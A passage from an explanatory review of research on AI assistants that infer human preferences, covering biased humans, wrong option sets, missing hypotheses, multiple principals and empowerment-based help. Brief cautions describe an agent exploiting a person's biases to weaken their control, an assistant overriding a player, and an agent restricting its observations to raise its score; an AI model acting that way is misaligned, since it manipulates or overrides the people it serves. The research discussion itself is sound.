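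In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in three simulated environments that, for some kinds and amounts of bias, an agent with the right model of a biased human inferred the reward better than an agent with the right model of a rational one. They also proved that there is no limit to how much more informative some biases can make a choice. They find this encouraging, because it is probably easier to learn how people are biased than to make people rational. However, they found that a wrong model of the bias can lead to poor inferences.

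An agent may therefore have to infer the bias and the preference together. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) presents an agent that does this while giving advice. The agent suggests an action, and the human either takes it or does something else. The agent assumes that the human first picks an action by the exponential formula, then compares it with the suggestion and is more likely to switch if the suggestion is much better.

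In one test, the task was to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places to visit. About half of the simulated humans had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. If one of them turns down a distant museum, the agent can't tell at first whether they dislike museums or are anchored to their route.

Suppose the agent initially considers both equally likely, and that anyone who isn't put off by the distance accepts a museum 90% of the time if they like museums and 10% of the time if they don't. The agent suggests a museum 800 metres away, which the human refuses, then one 200 metres away, which they accept.

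| Agent | Belief that the human likes museums, after the refusal | After the acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no bias | 10% | 50% |
| Considers the bias possible | 37% | 84% |

The second agent is also 85% sure by then that the human is anchored, so it knows to suggest places near the route.

In the simulated day trips, once the human had made more than 11 choices, the agent that inferred the bias produced significantly better plans than versions that assumed that everyone had it or that nobody did. De Peuter and Kaski found a similar advantage in a second test, where the human managed a stock of three products and was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. The simulated humans earned 185.5 points on average with advice and 123.7 without it. An agent that watched the human first and then took over earned 165.6.

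The agent that took over also inferred the human's bias, so that last comparison is better evidence for the value of advising than for the value of inferring bias. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advising agent's advantage to the human's freedom to ignore bad suggestions. This protection disappears if a bias makes the human accept them. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an agent with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control.

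In these tests, the agent knew what kind of bias to look for and only had to find out whether a particular human had it, or how strongly. Without such knowledge, the problem may have no solution. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot always separate a bias from a preference. In the office-supplies game, for example, a human with θ = 0.2 and β = 1 picks each option exactly as often as one with θ = 0.8 and β = −1, who prefers paperclips but tends to make the wrong choice. The second human seems implausible, but the agent can rule them out only by assuming in advance that people don't tend to choose the option they like less.

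### The human could not do, or did not know of, the better option

Suppose the wire for paperclips has run out, so the human makes two staples, the only option left. An agent that doesn't know about the wire still assumes the human had three options. At β = 1, the choice moves its belief in θ = 0.2 from 0.5 to 0.77, although the choice is no evidence of the human's preference. The agent makes the same mistake if there is plenty of wire but the human doesn't know that the machine can make paperclips.

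Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study this problem in robot arms for people with disabilities. Their example is a person who wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright but finds the joystick hard to use. The best this person can do is spill 75% of the coffee. Most movements the arm could make would spill less, so an agent that assumes the person could have chosen any of them concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

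We can calculate the size of the error in a simple case. Suppose the agent considers only two possible preferences, one where the reward is the share of the coffee kept in the cup and one where it is the share spilled. The agent initially considers them equally likely, and β = 5.

| Option set the agent assumes | Belief that the human wants the cup upright, after one attempt | After three identical attempts |
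|---|---|---|
| Spilling 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Spilling 75 or 100% (correct) | 78% | 98% |
| Spilling 75% only | 50% | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern is general when the human always picks the best option available to them. If the agent assumes the human has options that they don't, it becomes too confident, and in the worst case it is certain of the wrong preference. If it leaves out options that the human does have, it becomes too cautious, and in the worst case it learns nothing. In the second case it never rules out the true preference, because the best option in a large set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. They therefore recommend that an agent underestimate what people can do.

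The agent can't rely on the human to eventually show what else they can do, because people have no reason to demonstrate their worst attempts. Suppose the human can either tilt the cup or turn it over. At β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 attempts.

Jonnavittula and Losey's method generates alternatives that the human could probably have managed. It does this by adding small random errors to the human's attempt, removing some of the joystick commands, or making the joystick input steadier. If all these variations spill more coffee than the human did, the agent infers that the human was trying not to spill it.

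In a test of the method, ten students used a joystick to guide a robot arm through three tasks, including the one with the coffee. The method estimated the reward more accurately and led to lower regret than one that assumed people could make any movement. It also did better than a method that only added random errors. But every task was deliberately too hard for the students to do properly. For example, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved sideways. No task let people do exactly what they wanted, which would have made the usual assumption correct. The method also needs tuning, and the right settings may depend on the task.

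Another advantage of giving advice, as De Peuter and Kaski's agent does, is that the agent can tell the human about options they don't know about. If the agent suggests paperclips and the human understands the suggestion but still makes staples, they have turned paperclips down.

### The agent has not considered the true preference

If the true preference isn't on the agent's list, Bayes' rule moves the agent's belief towards the listed preference that best fits the choices. More data can make the agent almost certain of this wrong preference, because even a small advantage in fit adds up over many choices.

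The agent can become certain even when neither of its hypotheses fits the human's choices better than the other. Suppose the human needs paperclips and staples in pairs, so a pair is worth 1 point and an unpaired item is worth nothing. The agent considers only θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2. At β = 1, this human makes one of each 58% of the time, which doesn't change the agent's belief. Otherwise they mistakenly make two paperclips or two staples, with equal probability. Each mistake multiplies the odds by 3.3 in favor of one hypothesis or the other.

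Over 100 choices, the two kinds of mistake rarely cancel out exactly. The agent ends up more than 99% sure of one of its two hypotheses about 59% of the time, but which one is random. About 94% of the time, it makes 90 of a single item, which is worth nothing to this human. If it had ignored the human and made 50 of each item, the batch would have been worth 50 points.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured the harm done when an agent's list of possible goals omits the human's true goal. In a simulated grid, a human tried to reach one of the squares while surrounded by heavy blocks that the agent could move. When the agent considered two possible goals and one of them was right, the human always reached it. When the true goal was missing from the list, the human succeeded in only 55% of trials that began in the centre of the grid. In the failures, the agent put a block on top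 of the goal. The human then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the agent no new evidence, so the block stayed there.

Expanding the list to include every square as a possible goal did not solve the problem. The human succeeded in 50% of these trials, because the agent was often too uncertain to avoid blocking the right square. De Peuter and Kaski's agent was also overconfident. It could track only a sample of the possible rewards, and late in the planning task it had little uncertainty left but was still wrong.

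A designer can look for a missing preference by checking whether even the best-fitting hypothesis predicts the choices well. In the example with pairs, both hypotheses predict that the human will make one of each about 30 times in 100, but the human does so about 58 times. This is strong evidence that neither hypothesis is right, even when the agent is 99% sure of one of them.

The agent can build this check into its update by treating β as unknown too. If the human's mistakes are evenly balanced, the 100 choices are over 100,000 times more likely at β = 0 than at β = 1 under either hypothesis. The agent therefore concludes that, judged only by the hypotheses it considers, the human is choosing at random. This low confidence is a useful warning, and it also makes the agent nearly ignore the choices. Its belief stays close to 50%, so it makes 50 of each, which happens to be what the human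 needs.

The warning doesn't show what is missing, because a careless human, an unknown bias and a wrong option set can all make the choices look random. The agent still has to ask the human or hand the decision back. The check also fails if the missing preference leads to the same choices as one on the list. A human who needs only ten paperclips will make two paperclips just as reliably as one who wants as many as possible. The agent can therefore have good reason to be confident in the wrong preference and make 80 more paperclips than the human needs.

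### Several humans share the agent

So far, the human has had no reason to mislead the agent, because both want the same outcome. This changes when the agent serves several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* studies an agent that tries to maximise the total reward of everyone it serves, while each person cares only about their own, so people can gain by exaggerating or hiding what they want.

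The paper applies Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. Suppose people care very little about the demonstrations compared with what the agent does afterwards. If the agent follows a fixed rule without randomising, and each person has a best way to act whatever the others do, then the rule either allows only two possible outcomes or lets one person decide alone.

A demonstration in a shared task also has a direct result, so a person loses more by lying. The paper studies this with a "bandit apprentice" game. Each person knows what every arm is worth to them, and those values add up to 1. The agent lets people pull arms for a while and sees which ones they choose, but not what they earn. It then pulls an arm for everyone.

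Suppose three people share a kitchen. Each person first makes a dish for themselves, and the agent then cooks whichever dish the most people made, choosing at random if there is a tie. The first person makes soup and the second makes salad. The third values stew at 0.55, salad at 0.45 and soup at 0.

| What the third person does | Own dish | Expected value of the agent's dish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
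| Makes stew (honest) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Makes salad (misleading) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Misleading the agent leaves the third person only slightly better off here. If people told the agent what they wanted, the third person could lie without losing anything and would gain 0.12. If the agent watched each person cook three times before deciding, the third person would have to make salad at least twice to mislead it. They would lose 0.20 by doing so, more than they could gain.

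*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* proves that this holds more widely. The longer the agent watches, the less people can gain by lying, and in the limit everyone does best by being honest. With three people and three options, anyone who could gain by demonstrating a false preference could also gain by announcing one, but not the other way round. If two of them have picked the third person's second and third choices, and every way of dividing that person's value between the options is equally likely, a false announcement benefits that person in a third of cases and a false demonstration in a ninth.

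Even honest choices may not tell the agent enough. Suppose one person values soup at 0.6 and salad at 0.4, while another values stew at 0.6 and salad at 0.4. Salad is best for the two of them together, with a total of 0.8, but neither ever makes it. The agent sees only soup and stew, each worth 0.6 in total, so every meal it cooks is worth 0.2 less than salad. This problem doesn't arise with one person who chooses perfectly, because the agent only needs to know their favourite.

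The paper's remedy is to carry out a person's choice only if they haven't made it before. This gives people a reason to choose options in order of preference, which reveals their full ranking. The ranking doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to another, and the guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. The paper also shows that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning can be manipulated. In a grid simulation, one of two simulated people did better by taking a misleading route.

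### Helping without inferring a preference

Because inference can fail in so many ways, some researchers have proposed that the agent help people without working out what they want, by increasing their empowerment. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without randomness, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. A cook's empowerment is 0 bits with ingredients for only one dish, 1 bit with ingredients for two, and 3 bits with ingredients for eight. An agent can therefore increase the cook's empowerment by supplying ingredients for more dishes, even if it doesn't know which dish the cook wants to make.

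Du and colleagues trained agents with the following reward:

Agent's reward = ordinary reward + c × the human's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment matters. The experiment in the grid with the blocks compared this agent with agents that inferred the goal. The table shows how often the human reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

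| Agent | Human starts in a corner | Human starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, true goal on a list of two | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers the goal, true goal missing from the list | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, every square on the list | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |

The empowering agent never trapped the human, but the human took a longer route than with an agent that inferred the right goal. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is better when the list of goals is short and correct. They suggest combining the two methods. An agent that had blocked the goal by mistake would then move the block away if it switched to increasing empowerment.

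In another test of the idea, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. An agent shared the controls but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this game, so the agent estimated it by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how far apart the craft's final positions were. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this agent, compared with 17% with an agent trained without the empowerment bonus. They also found the game easier with the agent that had the bonus. They gave that agent a higher average rating for control, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

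The agent helped mainly by keeping the craft slow and stable, which nobody had programmed it to do. But when the bonus was too large, it overrode the player and hovered. This is a basic problem with the objective, which counts landing as a loss even when the player wants to land, because a craft that lands can no longer go almost anywhere.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the method for larger tasks. It measures how much the human's current action, given the present situation, helps to predict later situations. This quantity is the mutual information between the action and a later situation, and the agent maximises its discounted sum over the whole task. This measure counts only the influence the human has when acting as they normally do, which the paper calls effective empowerment. To estimate it, a neural network learns to predict later situations with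 and without the human's action as an input, and the agent's reward is the difference between the two predictions.

The paper also proves a link between this influence and the human's own reward. If the human follows the exponential choice model and the agent looks far enough ahead, then:

Human's average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment)

The result is an average over a very wide range of possible preferences, spread evenly across everything that could happen, so it does not guarantee that a particular person will benefit. The proof also assumes that the human could eventually reach any situation. The bound weakens as the human becomes more reliable. For the same amount of influence, it guarantees one-tenth as much reward at β = 10 as at β = 1.

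In the experiments, the agent shared a kitchen in the video game Overcooked with a simulated human, a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the pair's average score in three kitchens.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
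| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. In one example, the agent waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. But the agent that inferred the reward did little or no better than one that acted at random, so it was a weak baseline. Beating it doesn't show how the new method would compare with an agent that plans with a belief about the human's goal, like the ones Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft.

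The method also requires observing the human's actions, and the agent learns by trial and error. No real people took part in the experiments. The paper warns that an agent able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping.

A more serious objection is that people often want to give up options. The paper's example is a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An agent that only maximised their influence might try to stop them. The same problem arises at the end of almost any task. Adding the cream to the pan rules out the red sauce, so an empowering agent has little reason to help the human finish. It is most useful while they are still preparing.

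Empowerment also doesn't determine what an agent should do when it serves several people, since giving one person more control can leave others with less. The 2024 paper's method assumes a single person, and it cautions designers to consider whose influence they are increasing. The paper adds that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that takes control away from people, which someone could use against political opponents.
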